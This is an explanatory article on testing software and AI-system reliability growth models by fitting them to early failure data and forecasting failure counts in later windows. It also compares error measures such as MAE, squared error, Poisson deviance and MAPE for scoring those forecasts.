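# Testing reliability models by forecasting failure counts in later time windows

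## Failure counts and the models that describe them

A reliability model describes mathematically how often a system fails over time. Engineers use such models to judge whether software is ready for release, or whether a fleet of self-driving cars is improving. The models make quite different assumptions, and one way to choose among them is to fit each to the early part of a failure record, forecast the number of failures in the later part, and compare the forecast with the actual count. Most of the terms used in this test come from elementary probability.

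### From a log to an intensity

Failure counts come from a log that records the time of each event the study defines as a failure. *Quantifying Software Validation* (Musa and Ackerman, 1989) includes part of such a log from a software system test. The first failure came after 3 seconds of processor time, and the next three followed at gaps of 30, 113 and 81 seconds, so the first four failure times are 3, 33, 146 and 227 seconds. The log runs to 98 failures in about 11 hours of processor time, and by the end the gaps had grown to 1,261 and 1,800 seconds.

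The counting process N(t) is the number of failures up to time t. In this log, N(100) is 2 and N(200) is 3. The graph of N(t) rises by one at each failure, and here it rises quickly at first and then more and more slowly.

The intensity λ(t) measures how steeply the expected number of failures is rising at time t. It is the expected number of failures in a short interval just after t, divided by the interval's length, in the limit as that length shrinks to zero. Its unit is failures per hour, or per whatever unit the log uses. Rasmussen (2018), in *Lecture Notes*, stresses that this expectation is conditional on everything that has happened before t. The conditioning makes no difference in the simplest models but a large difference when failures trigger other failures.

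Adding up the intensity over a longer stretch gives the expected count:

m(t) = ∫₀ᵗ λ(s) ds

The expected number of failures between two moments is the area under the intensity curve between them. If the intensity falls linearly from 6 to 2 failures an hour over ten hours, the expected count is 40. The actual count will probably differ from 40, and the likely size of the difference depends on the probability model.

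### Poisson models and what they assume about repair

The simplest model is the homogeneous Poisson process, in which λ never changes. The waits between failures are independent of one another and average 1/λ, and the expected count is m = λt. The probability of exactly n failures is

P(N = n) = e^(−m) · mⁿ / n!

If failures follow a Poisson distribution with an expected count of 4, the chance of seeing exactly four is about 20 percent, and the chance of seeing none is about 2 percent. The variance of a Poisson count equals its mean. Counts whose variance exceeds their mean are overdispersed. Musa and Ackerman recommend a constant failure rate for software that nobody is changing, such as the firmware in a computer terminal.

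Software changes during testing because people fix it. A nonhomogeneous Poisson process keeps the formula above and the independence of failures in separate stretches of time, but lets λ(t) vary along a fixed curve. Most reliability growth models are of this kind, with an intensity that falls as engineers find and remove faults. Three curves are common. The parameters a and b have different meanings in each row.

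| Model | Expected count m(t) | Intensity λ(t) | In the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto | a(1 − e^(−bt)) | ab · e^(−bt) | count levels off at a |
| Musa-Okumoto | a · ln(1 + bt) | ab / (1 + bt) | count keeps rising, ever more slowly |
| Power law | a · t^b | ab · t^(b−1) | depends on whether b is below or above 1 |

The Goel-Okumoto model assumes a finite expected number of faults, a, each with the same constant chance per unit of time, b, of causing a failure. The intensity is then b times the expected number of faults still undiscovered, λ = b(a − m), and solving that equation gives the formula in the table. *A Survey of Software Reliability Models* (2013) also lists the assumption that faults are removed instantly and perfectly. Musa and Ackerman, who use the same curve under the name "basic execution-time model", make weaker assumptions. Repairs may be late or imperfect, as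 long as testers do not count repeat failures from a known fault and each correction lowers the intensity by the same amount on average. Their fit to the 98 failures gives an estimated eventual total of 105.

The assumption that every fault causes failures at the same rate is a strong one. In most programs some code runs constantly and some almost never, so a few faults cause most of the failures. The Musa-Okumoto model fits such programs better. Its intensity is λ = λ₀ · e^(−θm), where λ₀ is the starting intensity, θ sets how fast it drops, and m is the expected number of failures so far. Each expected failure therefore cuts the intensity by the same percentage rather than the same amount. Suppose testing starts at 10 failures an hour. If every failure and its repair lower the intensity by 0.1, it reaches zero after 100 failures. If they lower it by about 1 percent of its current value,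 it is still 3.7 an hour after 100 failures and never reaches zero, so the model sets no limit on the number of faults.

The power law, also known as the Duane or Crow-AMSAA model, also applies to hardware. The failure intensity falls when b is below 1, stays constant when b equals 1, and rises when b is above 1, as in a machine that wears out. ReliaSoft's *Repairable Systems Analysis*, a help page from a maker of reliability software, bases the model on "minimal repair", where the mechanic does just enough to get the system running again. A repair then improves nothing, and the intensity depends only on the system's age. When engineers apply the curve to a product under development, with b below 1, it describes the improvement seen in the failure record but is not derived from a theory of individual faults.

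### When one failure brings on others

In a Poisson process a bad hour has no bearing on the next one. That is doubtful for systems in which one part feeds another. Pan, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A Computationally Efficient Learning of Artificial Intelligence System Reliability Considering Error Propagation*, study the perception system of a self-driving car, where cameras and laser sensors feed object detectors and the detectors feed a module that works out where each object is. A noisy image can lead to a missed car, and a missed car to a wrong map of the road. Their triggering model gives each module a constant baseline for errors of its own making, then adds a contribution for every earlier error in the stage before it:

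λ(t) = λ₀ + Σ α · e^(−β(t − tᵢ))

The sum runs over the upstream errors at times tᵢ before t. Each error immediately raises the intensity by α, and this increase decays at rate β. With β = 0.3, the increase halves every 2.3 units of time. Pan and colleagues justify the decay by noting that a car acts mainly on its latest sensor data, so new readings soon override old mistakes. Each upstream error triggers α/β downstream errors on average, which is the area under the curve of its added intensity.

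Pan and colleagues define the model as above, but in their numerical experiment they write the contribution as αβ · e^(−β(t − tᵢ)), which makes the expected number of triggered errors equal to α. The experiment uses a baseline of 0.5, two upstream modules that each produce 0.2 errors per unit of time, and α = β = 0.3 throughout. These values give a long-run intensity of 0.62 under the experiment's formula but 0.90 under the definition, so anyone reusing them needs to use the experiment's formula as well.

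A Hawkes process, which Alan Hawkes introduced in 1971, models events that trigger more events of their own kind. Earthquakes and their aftershocks are the classic case. Laub, Lee and colleagues (2024) explain in *Hawkes Models And Their Applications* that triggered events go on to trigger others, so α/β, the average number of events each event triggers directly, must stay below 1 for the process to settle to a steady average rate. In Rasmussen's example, with a baseline of 0.5, α = 0.9 and β = 1, each spontaneous event still brings nine descendants on average, and the long-run rate is 5, ten times the baseline. The timing of a forecast also matters, because the intensity is high straight after a burst of events and close to the baseline after a quiet spell.

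### Exposure

Calendar time is often the wrong measure of exposure to failure. If a fleet of self-driving cars covers 100,000 miles in one month and 200,000 the next, with a constant rate of one disengagement per 10,000 miles, it will record 10 disengagements and then 20. (A disengagement is an occasion when the system or the safety driver decides that the human must take over.) A model that uses only calendar time will fit a rising intensity, even though the cars have not become less reliable.

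The remedy is to account for exposure, the amount of use during which failures could occur. *Reliability Analysis of Artificial Intelligence Systems Using Recurrent Events Data* (Hong, Min and colleagues, 2021) models the intensity of each car as λ₀(t) · x(t), where x(t) is the distance it drives per day, in thousands of miles, and λ₀(t) is the event rate per thousand miles. The growth curve is used for λ₀(t), and the expected count is the integral of the product over time. The paper applies this model to California test reports from December 2017 to November 2019. Waymo reported 224 disengagements in 2.7 million miles, or 0.083 per thousand miles, while Zoox reported 58 in fewer than 100,000 miles, or 0.593 per thousand miles. Waymo's rate was about a seventh of Zoox's, although it reported nearly four times as many disengagements.

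Even that comparison is rough, since Zoox tested in downtown San Francisco and the reports do not separate busy streets from freeways. The right unit depends on the system. Musa and Ackerman use processor time because software that nobody runs never fails. For an algorithm inside a larger product, Hong, Lian and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical Perspectives on Reliability of Artificial Intelligence Systems*, suggest counting the calls to it.

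### Fitting a curve to the past

The usual way to set the parameters of any of these models is maximum likelihood: choose the values under which the actual log would have been most probable. For failures at times t₁ to tₙ in a record of length T, the likelihood is

L = λ(t₁) · λ(t₂) · … · λ(tₙ) · exp(−∫₀ᵀ λ(s) ds)

The product is large when the intensity is high at the failure times. The exponential shrinks as the total intensity grows, which lowers the likelihood of a curve that is high during quiet stretches. For a constant rate, the likelihood is highest at n/T. In Musa and Ackerman's log that is 98 failures over 11.03 hours, or 8.9 an hour, which is too low for the hectic start and too high for the calm end. The other models generally need a numerical search, and Laub and colleagues relay a warning that the likelihood can be so flat near its peak that the answer depends on where the search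 began. When the peak is flat, quite different parameter values also fit the log almost equally well.

This is where fit and forecast come apart. Consider a Goel-Okumoto curve with a = 100 and b = 0.1 per week, and a Musa-Okumoto curve with a = 61.9 and b = 0.1776. Their expected cumulative counts are:

| Week | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 39.3 | 39.3 |
| 10 | 63.2 | 63.2 |
| 20 | 86.5 | 93.8 |
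| 40 | 98.2 | 129.5 |

Over the first ten weeks, the curves always differ by less than one failure. A Poisson count with a mean of 63 has a standard deviation of about 8, so a log of that length could not reliably distinguish them. Over the next thirty weeks, however, one curve forecasts 35 failures and the other 66. The difference comes entirely from the assumption about repair, specifically whether there is a last fault, and ten weeks of data provide little evidence about that.

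Curves that fit real records about equally well can also imply very different numbers of later failures. Hong, Min and colleagues fitted Waymo's disengagements with the Musa-Okumoto curve and with two curves that level off, Gompertz and Weibull. They compared the fits by AIC, which combines the likelihood with a penalty for extra parameters; lower scores are better. The three scores were 2769.78, 2769.70 and 2770.60, too close to favor any curve. But the Gompertz fit implies that a car driving a thousand miles every day would have about 86 disengagements in its lifetime, some 60 of them within the study's two years, while the Musa-Okumoto fit implies no limit. A spline, a more flexible curve built from short polynomial pieces, scored more than 13 points lower than all three, but its pieces end on the last day of the data, so it gives no usable forecast beyond that day.

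Huynh (2026), in *An Executable Audit of Software Reliability Growth Models*, reports a logistic growth model fitted to the first 14 days of the IBM Entry failure history. The curve steepens throughout those 14 days, but when extended to day 21 without refitting, it starts to flatten at about day 14.6. This forecast slowdown begins after the fitted data end, and it comes from the formula.

Assumptions that held in the past may also fail in the future. The National Research Council's *Reliability Growth* (2015), a study of US defense systems, concludes that software growth models have "at best, limited use" for predicting the reliability of a system in development. Its main reason is that corrections sometimes introduce new defects, so the failure rate can rise again after a long decline. With fixed parameters, none of the three growth curves in the first table can represent such a rise, because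 their intensity keeps falling once it starts to fall.

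## The held-out window and the predicted count

An analyst can test a model's forecasts on a completed failure record by fitting the model only to the earlier part and predicting the failure count in the later part. If the record ran long enough, this test would clearly distinguish the two growth curves that agreed for ten weeks and later differed by 31 failures.

### From a fitted curve to a forecast

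The test needs a forecast origin τ and a window length Δ. The fitting window is [0, τ) and the held-out window is [τ, τ + Δ). The analyst estimates the parameters from the fitting window alone, including any quiet stretch between the last failure and τ. The predicted count is the area under the fitted intensity over the held-out window:

predicted count = ∫[τ, τ+Δ] λ̂(s) ds = m̂(τ + Δ) − m̂(τ)

The hats mark functions computed with the fitted parameters. The observed count is the number of failures logged in the same window, and the forecast error is the difference between the predicted and observed counts.

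Suppose a Goel-Okumoto fit to the first 100 hours of testing gives a = 100 and b = 0.01 per hour. Then m̂(100) = 100(1 − e^(−1)) = 63.2 and m̂(120) = 100(1 − e^(−1.2)) = 69.9, so the model predicts 6.7 failures in the next 20 hours. A constant rate fitted to the same log, with 63 failures in 100 hours, predicts 0.63 × 20 = 12.6. The forecasts differ because the Goel-Okumoto intensity falls from 1 failure an hour at the start to 0.37 after 100 hours, while the constant rate averages over the whole fitting window.

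When exposure varies, the forecaster needs a figure for the miles or hours of use in the later window as well as a fitted curve. In a triggering model, the intensity inside the window depends on events after τ, so the forecaster has to average over the possible sequences of events in the window.

Choosing τ in advance is safer than setting it at the time of a failure. If τ is the time of the nth failure, the natural estimate of a constant rate, n/τ, is too high on average by a factor of n/(n − 1). With ten failures, the estimate is about 11 percent too high on average.

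*Statistical Modelling of Software Reliability* (Miller, 1991), a progress report to NASA, reprints a large test of this kind that Miller ran with Peter Keiller of IBM. They took 20 software failure logs and placed the origin at 10 percent of each log's running time, then at 20 percent, and so on up to 90. At each origin they fitted six growth curves to the earlier data and forecast the number of failures in the rest of the log. A bad forecast can result from the fitting method rather than the curve, so Keiller and Miller treat the curve, the fitting method and the forecast as a single "prediction system". In their test, three of the curves had three parameters each, and their general-purpose search may not always have found the best values for them.

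### Window counts and running totals

Suppose the log then shows 10 failures in the 20 hours after τ. The Goel-Okumoto forecast is 3.3 failures too low. That error is 33 percent of the 10 failures in the window, but 4.5 percent of the 73 failures now in the log.

| Forecast for the next 20 hours | Predicted count | Miss | Share of the 73 in total | Share of the 10 in the window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
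| Goel-Okumoto | 6.7 | 3.3 too low | 4.5% | 33% |
| Constant rate | 12.6 | 2.6 too high | 3.6% | 26% |
| No further failures | 0 | 10 too low | 13.7% | 100% |

Scoring a forecast on the running total gives the model credit for failures that were logged before the forecast began. Here, 63 of the 73 failures were already in the log, so a forecast of no further failures would be off by only 14 percent of the total.

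The choice of divisor affects how good the models look, but not which one comes closer on one log at one origin, since both misses are divided by the same number. It also matters when an analyst averages over many origins, because misses in late, sparse windows are small when divided by the total and hardly affect the average.

The running total nevertheless has a long history in software reliability. Iannino, Musa and colleagues (1984), in *Criteria for Software Reliability Model Comparisons*, proposed criteria to help managers choose among the many models. Musa, Iannino and Okumoto then wrote *Software Reliability* (1987), the standard textbook of the 1980s, and later researchers took the test of "predictive validity" from this group's work. Wagner and Fischer (2005), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, call predictive validity the "hardest"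 of their five criteria. The others are capability, quality of assumptions, applicability and simplicity.

In this test, q is the number of failures observed by the end of testing, at time t_q. The analyst fits the model to the failures up to an earlier time t_e, extends the curve to t_q, and computes

relative error = (m̂(t_q) − q) / q

A positive error means the model predicted too many failures. The analyst repeats the calculation for several values of t_e and plots the errors against t_e/t_q, the fraction of the record used for fitting.

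Wagner and Fischer note that the error approaches zero as t_e approaches t_q. This would happen with almost any model, because near the end the fitted data include nearly all of q. Maximum likelihood fits of the Goel-Okumoto, Musa-Okumoto and power-law curves always make m̂(τ) equal the number of failures observed by τ, so the error at t_e = t_q is zero even if the curve has entirely the wrong shape.

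Keiller and Miller divided each error by the window's own count instead, and the errors were still large. The Musa-Okumoto curve had the lowest average error of the six. Fitted to the first tenth of each log, it missed the count in the rest by 91 percent on average. Fitted to the first nine-tenths, it still missed the count in the last tenth by 40 percent. Part of that error comes from very small counts. One log had 99 failures in its first nine-tenths and one after that, where the curve predicted about 3.5. The miss of 2.5 is 2.5 percent of the log's total but 250 percent of the window's count. If the window had been empty, the percentage would be undefined. Keiller and Miller avoided this problem only because each of their logs happened to have a failure in its last tenth.

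Neither divisor shows whether a model always predicts too many failures or errs in both directions. *Predictability of software-reliability models* (Malaiya, Karunanithi and Verma, 1992) therefore reports each model's average error throughout the testing phase and its average tendency to over- or underestimate.

### Fit, shuffled data and remaining faults

Goodness of fit measures how closely a curve follows the failures used to estimate its parameters. Keiller and Miller tried selecting forecasting curves by fit, using whichever of the six had the highest likelihood at each origin. Averaged over all logs and origins, these forecasts were off by 93 percent of the window's count, compared with 65 percent when the Musa-Okumoto curve was used every time. The comparison is a little unfair because nobody could have known in advance that Musa-Okumoto would do best on these logs, and because raw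 likelihood favors curves with more parameters.

AIC, the fit score with a penalty for extra parameters, corrects for the second problem. Hewamalage, Ackermann and Bergmeir (2022) report in *Forecast Evaluation for Data Scientists* that, for time series models in large samples, choosing the model with the lowest AIC amounts to choosing the one with the lowest squared error one step ahead. Because this result concerns forecasts only one step ahead, it gives little assurance when the window is thirty weeks long.

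Papers do not always use the labels this way. In *Prediction of fault count data using genetic programming*, Afzal, Torkar and Feldt model weekly fault counts from three telecom projects with formulas that a program combines and mutates. They build each model on two-thirds of the weeks and keep 10 or 11 weeks for testing. They call two of their five measures "goodness of fit", but they compute these on the held-out weeks as well, so both are forecast scores.

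Most machine learning work instead holds data out by random cross-validation. The analyst shuffles the data, cuts it into, say, five parts, and fits the model five times, each time leaving out one part for testing. In a failure log divided into weeks, this scatters the test weeks among the training weeks. A model predicting week 12 may already have been fitted to weeks 11 and 13. Hewamalage and colleagues point out that the task then becomes filling in missing values rather than forecasting.

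For growth curves, shuffling the weeks defeats the purpose of the test. The two curves that nearly coincide for ten weeks would predict held-out weeks in that period about equally well, so shuffled data could not separate them. If the analyst shuffles all forty weeks, the fit uses data from later weeks, which show how far the intensity eventually fell. A forecaster at week 10 has to guess this. Using information from after the forecast origin in the fit is called leakage.

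Hewamalage and colleagues defend shuffling for short series if the model predicts each value from a fixed number of preceding values, the series is stationary (its statistical behavior does not change over time), and the model's errors are uncorrelated. A log with a falling failure rate is not stationary, so it does not meet these conditions. They also warn that leakage can occur before any model runs, for instance when someone smooths or rescales the whole series before splitting it. Picking the growth curve after looking at a plot of the complete log has much the same effect, and no software check will catch it.

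The number of faults remaining is a different target. Wood, at the computer maker Tandem, describes using growth models on system test data to predict how many defects are left, as a guide to whether the software is ready to ship. In the worked example, the Goel-Okumoto fit implies that 36.8 faults remain at hour 100, of which 6.7 should show up within the next 20 hours. The Musa-Okumoto curve that matches it over the first 100 hours, with a = 61.9 and b = 0.01776, predicts 7.5 failures in the same window but sets no limit on the number of faults remaining. The failure count in such a short window cannot distinguish between these predictions, so a good forecast there is very weak evidence about the remaining faults. An estimate of remaining faults also cannot be checked against an observed count until people have used the software for long enough to find them.

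### Where to split the record

The choice of τ and Δ can decide which model wins. With τ fixed at 100 hours, the three models of the example make these predictions:

| Held-out window | Goel-Okumoto | Musa-Okumoto | Constant rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 to 120 hours | 6.7 | 7.5 | 12.6 |
| 100 to 160 hours | 16.6 | 20.1 | 37.8 |
| 100 to 400 hours | 35.0 | 66.3 | 189 |

Suppose the Goel-Okumoto curve is exactly right and the counts are Poisson. In a 20-hour window, the count will still land closer to the constant-rate forecast about 14 percent of the time, as the 10 failures in the worked example did. A 60-hour window cuts that chance to below 1 percent. The Musa-Okumoto forecast is much harder to distinguish from Goel-Okumoto's. It comes closer to the count 35 percent of the time over 20 hours and 31 percent over 60. Only something like the 300-hour window brings that below 1 percent.

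This favors long windows, but a long window leaves less of the record for fitting and gives the code, the testers or the traffic more time to change. Long and short windows also test different abilities. Hewamalage and colleagues contrast forecasts one step ahead, where recent ups and downs may dominate, with forecasts 400 steps ahead, where only trend and season may matter. A triggering model could be excellent for the hour after a burst of errors and no better than a constant rate for the following month. *Sliding simulation*, a paper on forecasting methods, describes a method that selects a separate model for each forecast horizon by its past accuracy at that horizon. On 111 series from an earlier forecasting competition, this method beat the competition's best by a wide margin.

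Keiller and Miller's experiment shows how much the ranking of models can depend on τ. The Musa-Okumoto curve had the lowest average error at six of their nine origins. Goel-Okumoto had the lowest at 40 and 80 percent of the running time, though only narrowly at 40 (67 percent against 69). A Weibull curve, a three-parameter relative of Goel-Okumoto, was best at 70 percent but worst of the six at 10 and 90 percent. Anyone who had run only a 70:30 split on these logs, an ordinary choice, would have recommended the Weibull curve. Every window ran to the end of the log, so τ and Δ changed together and their effects cannot be separated.

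An analyst who tries several splits and reports the most flattering one is more likely to favor a model that is no better. Hansen and Timmermann (2012), in *Choice of Sample Split in Out-of-Sample Forecast Evaluation*, calculated the size of this effect for regression forecasts in economics. They compared a simple model with a larger one whose single extra term has no predictive value. A test at the 5 percent level should declare the larger model better 5 percent of the time, but the rate rises to about 15 percent when the researcher may pick any split between 10 and 90 percent of the data. The false results are concentrated at late splits, where the evaluation window is short. Searching only between 80 and 90 percent of the data is enough to raise the rate above 10 percent.

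Their figures are for squared errors in regressions, so the rates for failure counts will differ, but in both cases each extra split is another chance to get a good result by luck. Hansen and Timmermann point out that a research community can search collectively, if later authors copy the splits that worked for earlier ones. The simple protection is to fix τ and Δ before fitting anything, and the other is to report results for many splits.

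### Moving the forecast origin

To report many splits systematically, the analyst moves the forecast origin forward through the record, fitting up to hour 100 and forecasting hours 100 to 120, then fitting up to hour 120 and forecasting hours 120 to 140, and so on. Forecasters call this rolling-origin evaluation. Tashman (2000) reviewed the practice in *Out-of-sample tests of forecasting accuracy* and found that researchers had paid little formal attention to how they split their series. For a single series, he recommends using rolling origins and several test periods, and re-estimating the parameters at each origin.

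With a moving origin, unlike a single split, the result doesn't depend on one stretch of the record. If testers received a large batch of new code just after hour 100, a single window there would mostly measure the effect of that batch. Hewamalage and colleagues consider one fixed origin insufficient for many practical purposes, but they see a use for it in competitions, where the organizers can keep the test data secret. When the origin moves, each held-out window joins the fitting data at the next step, so a small programming error can add a window before the model has forecast it, and outsiders will find that hard to detect.

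As the origin advances, the fitting window can either grow or keep its length by dropping the oldest data. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail sales forecasts, reports that most practitioners let it grow, especially when the series is short, as failure logs usually are. Dropping old data makes sense after a major change to the system. Keiller and Miller made similar cuts by hand. They cut one log off at its 288th failure because the code changed heavily there, and kept only the last 100 failures of another log after several such changes.

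Restarting the clock at zero after such a cut is harmless for Goel-Okumoto and Musa-Okumoto curves, because the later part of each keeps the same form, with a smaller a for Goel-Okumoto and a smaller b for Musa-Okumoto. The later part of a power law is not a power law in time measured from the cut unless the rate is constant, so an analyst who resets the clock is testing a different power-law model from the one that described the full record.

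Re-estimating the parameters at each origin also matters more for some models than for others. New failures change a Poisson growth curve's forecast only if its parameters are re-estimated. With a fixed at 100 and b at 0.01, the predicted count for hours 120 to 140 is 5.5, whether there were 2 failures or 20 in the previous 20 hours. A triggering model's forecast responds to recent events even when its parameters are fixed.

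Forecasts from closely spaced origins are not independent tests, because their windows overlap. In a 200-hour log, starting at hour 100 and moving a 20-hour window forward 20 hours at a time gives five windows laid end to end. Moving it forward 5 hours at a time gives 17, but each shares 15 of its 20 hours with the next, and a burst of failures at hour 137 appears in four of them. If failures follow a Poisson process with a constant rate, counts in neighboring windows have a correlation of 0.75, and the average count over all 17 windows is only as precise as an average over 4.6 independent ones. This is slightly less precise than the average over the five separate windows, because the hours at either end of the stretch fall into fewer of the overlapping windows than those in the middle.

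Non-overlapping windows are better, but they are still not fully independent tests. The fit at hour 120 uses all the data from the fit at hour 100 and adds a little. If an unusual first day of testing has pushed the estimate of b too high, some of that error remains in every later forecast.

The overlap is greatest when all the windows end at the same time, as they do in Musa's test and in Keiller and Miller's experiment. The last tenth of each log is in all nine of its held-out windows, so a late surge of failures that no model predicted adds to the error at every origin.

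## Mean absolute error and other measures for counts

A test over many windows, or over many runs of a simulation, leaves the analyst with a list of forecast errors, and some formula has to turn that list into a score. A common choice is the mean absolute error (MAE):

MAE = (1/R) · Σ |predicted count − observed count|

The sum is over R windows or runs. The formula ignores the sign of each error, so a forecast that is 2 too high and another that is 2 too low give an average error of 2, not 0. Pan and colleagues score their triggering model this way. They simulated seven driving scenarios thirty times each, for 200 seconds per run. They then fitted the models to the first 180 seconds and forecast the number of errors in the last 20. They give no reason for choosing MAE, but the choice matters because MAE favors a different kind of forecast from the one a fitted intensity gives.

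### The median and the mean

Suppose a forecaster knows the exact distribution of the count and wants the lowest expected absolute error. Raising the forecast by a small amount increases the error for every outcome below it and reduces the error for every outcome above it, by that same amount. This lowers the expected error as long as more than half of the probability lies above the forecast, so the best forecast is the median. For squared error, the best forecast is the mean.

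The area under an intensity curve is an expected count, which is a mean. Failure counts cannot fall below zero and usually have a long upper tail, so their mean and median can differ, unlike those of a symmetric distribution.

The difference is easiest to see when failures are rare. If the count is Poisson with a mean of 0.5, the window is empty 60.7 percent of the time. A forecast of zero is wrong by the number of failures that occur, so its expected absolute error is 0.50. A forecast of 0.5, the true mean, is wrong by 0.5 in every empty window, which adds 0.303 to the expected error. Windows with failures add another 0.303, for a total of 0.61. A forecast of zero therefore has a lower expected MAE than the mean forecast from a model with exactly the right intensity.

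*Error measures*, a textbook chapter on demand forecasting, gives the same warning for Poisson means of 0.05, 0.3 and 0.6. The median is zero in all three cases, as it is for any Poisson mean below about 0.69.

Gneiting (2009), in *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts*, produced a similar result with simulated prices of a volatile asset. One forecaster knew the process and reported the true mean for the next day, while another reported 0.05 every day. Over 100,000 days, the constant forecast had the lower MAE, 0.96 against 0.97. The best forecast under MAE was 45.5 percent of the true mean, with an MAE of 0.86.

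The problem almost disappears for larger Poisson counts, because the median is never more than 0.7 below the mean, and at a mean of 10 the two are equal. It returns when counts are overdispersed. For example, a geometric distribution with a mean of 10 has a variance of 110, compared with 10 for the Poisson, and a median of 7. Forecasting 7 gives an expected absolute error of 7.26, while forecasting the true mean gives 7.71. Triggering models produce errors in clusters, so their counts are overdispersed and the median can lie well below the integrated intensity.

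Gneiting recommends telling forecasters in advance which score will apply, or naming the quantity they should report and choosing a score that suits it. To use MAE, an analyst can simulate the fitted model many times over the held-out window and report the median of the simulated counts. An analyst who wants to keep the integrated intensity as the forecast should use a score for which the mean is the best forecast.

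### The noise floor

Even a perfect model misses, because counts vary by chance. For a Poisson count N with mean μ, the average miss of the true mean has an exact formula. Deviations above and below the mean balance, so the expected absolute error is twice the expected shortfall:

E|N − μ| = 2 · Σ (μ − n) · pₙ, summed over n = 0, 1, …, ⌊μ⌋

Here pₙ is the Poisson probability of n failures and ⌊μ⌋ is μ rounded down. Since n · pₙ = μ · pₙ₋₁, each term equals μ(pₙ − pₙ₋₁). When the terms are added, everything cancels except the last probability:

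noise floor = 2μ · p₍⌊μ⌋₎ = 2e^(−μ) · μ^(⌊μ⌋+1) / ⌊μ⌋!

For large μ this is close to √(2μ/π), or about 0.8 times the square root of μ. With a constant rate of 0.5 failures an hour, it gives:

| Window | Expected count | Noise floor | Share of expected count |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 0.5 | 0.61 | 121% |
| 20 hours | 10 | 2.50 | 25% |
| 80 hours | 40 | 5.04 | 13% |
| 200 hours | 100 | 7.97 | 8% |

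The model is perfect in every row, yet its MAE is 13 times larger in the longest window than in the shortest. An MAE of 2.5 would be the best possible for the 20-hour window but poor for the 1-hour window. MAEs are therefore not comparable between windows of different lengths or between scenarios with different failure rates.

*How Good Is a "Good" Forecast?*, an article for business forecasters, also separates avoidable from unavoidable error, treating bias as avoidable in principle and part of the remaining error as unavoidable. For failure counts, the unavoidable part depends on how much the counts scatter. The geometric count with a mean of 10 has a noise floor of 7.71, three times the Poisson value. An analyst who compared a correct model of such clustered failures with the Poisson floor would wrongly conclude that the model could be much improved. A fitted model will usually do somewhat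 worse than even the correct floor, because its parameters are estimates.

### Squared error and Poisson deviance

The mean squared error (MSE) replaces each absolute error with its square. Its expected value has a convenient form:

expected squared error = variance of the count + (forecast − true mean)²

Expected squared error is the variance of the count plus the squared difference between the forecast and the true mean. It is lowest, and equal to the variance, only when the forecast is the true mean. For a Poisson count with a mean of 0.5, forecasting the mean scores 0.50 and forecasting zero scores 0.75, so the correct model gets the lower (better) score.

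Squared error belongs to a large family of scores with this property. Gneiting reviews a theorem by the statistician Leonard Savage which shows that, under mild conditions, a score favors the mean for every distribution exactly when it has the form

S(x, y) = φ(y) − φ(x) − φ′(x)(y − x)

where x is the forecast, y is the observed count and φ is a convex function, one that curves upward. Choosing φ(x) = x² gives the squared error. Choosing φ(x) = x · ln x and doubling the result gives the Poisson deviance:

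deviance = 2 · [y · ln(y/x) − y + x]

When the observed count y is zero, the deviance is twice the forecast x. When the forecast is close to the count, the deviance is close to (y − x)²/x, the squared error divided by the Poisson variance. A miss of 5 therefore adds much more to the score when the forecast was 4 than when it was 400. The deviance also penalizes low forecasts more than high ones that miss by the same amount. If 10 failures occur, a forecast of 5 scores 3.86 and a forecast of 15 scores 1.89. A forecast of exactly zero has infinite deviance if any failure occurs, so one late failure can make the average deviance very large for a growth curve that has almost leveled off.

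The worked example from the previous section shows how these scores behave on an easy comparison and a hard one. Suppose again that its Goel-Okumoto curve is exactly right, so that the count for hours 100 to 120 is Poisson with a mean of 6.7. The expected scores are:

| Forecast | Predicted count | Absolute error | Squared error | Deviance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goel-Okumoto (true) | 6.7 | 2.07 | 6.67 | 1.03 |
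| Musa-Okumoto | 7.5 | 2.20 | 7.28 | 1.12 |
| Constant rate | 12.6 | 5.98 | 41.8 | 4.41 |

All three scores rank the forecasts correctly and easily show that the constant-rate forecast is poor. But the Musa-Okumoto forecast scores only 6 to 9 percent worse than the true one on any of them. Almost all of its score comes from random variation in the counts, which affects the true forecast too, so changing the scoring formula won't do much to separate two models whose forecasts differ by less than one failure.

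The average deviance is close to 1 for a correct Poisson model, provided the expected count isn't much below 0.5. An average well above 1 may mean that the predicted means are wrong, or that they are fine but the counts are overdispersed. These scores evaluate only the predicted mean, so they can't test a prediction of scatter. *Comparative evaluation of point process forecasts* (2021) notes that no score for the variance alone makes the true variance the best forecast, although such scores exist for the mean and variance together. Testing the whole forecast distribution requires probability scores.

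### Signed bias

The mean error, also called the bias, is the average of predicted minus observed counts with the signs left in. The sign matters when choosing a release date, because predicting 5 failures too many may delay the release, while predicting 5 too few may lead to releasing software that isn't ready.

Bias alone is a poor measure of accuracy because errors in opposite directions cancel. *Error measures* illustrates this with monthly demand that alternates between 10 and 12. A constant forecast of 11 has no bias but is off by 1 every month. A forecast that alternates between 9.5 and 11.5 is always too low, but only by 0.5. Malaiya and colleagues call their measures of accuracy and bias "average error" and "average bias".

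Bias takes a long time to detect when failures are rare. If the expected count is 0.05 per window, there is a 37 percent chance that twenty consecutive windows will contain no failures. A correct model would then appear to predict too many failures in every window.

### Percentage errors

The mean absolute percentage error (MAPE) adjusts for scale by dividing each absolute error by the observed count, then averages the results. It is undefined when an observed count is zero, which happens in 13.5 percent of windows for a Poisson count with a mean of 2. Some software skips these windows, so forecasting 100 failures for a window that has none does not affect a model's score.

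Small counts inflate percentage errors, as in Keiller and Miller's test, and this affects which forecast scores best. *Error measures* uses the roll of a die as an example. The average roll is 3.5, and always forecasting 3.5 gives an expected MAPE of 71 percent. Forecasting 3 lowers it to 61 percent, and forecasting 2 lowers it to 52 percent. Overshooting a roll of 1 can give an error of several hundred percent, while undershooting a roll of 6 can never give an error above 100 percent. MAPE therefore favors low forecasts, and in reliability work a low forecast makes the system look safer than it is.

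The common repairs have problems of their own:

- Dividing by the forecast instead of the count favors high forecasts. In Gneiting's simulation, a forecaster who always reported 5 beat the one who reported the true mean, which averaged about 1.
- Dividing by the average of forecast and count, as in the "symmetric" MAPE, gives 200 percent for every empty window, whether the forecast was 0.1 or 100.
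- Dividing the sum of all absolute errors by the sum of all counts works unless every window is empty. But the result is just MAE divided by the average count, so the best forecast is still the median.

Hewamalage and colleagues regularly find papers in leading AI conferences and journals that use MAPE on data for which it is clearly inadequate. MAPE is hard to justify for failure counts unless every window contains a good number of failures.

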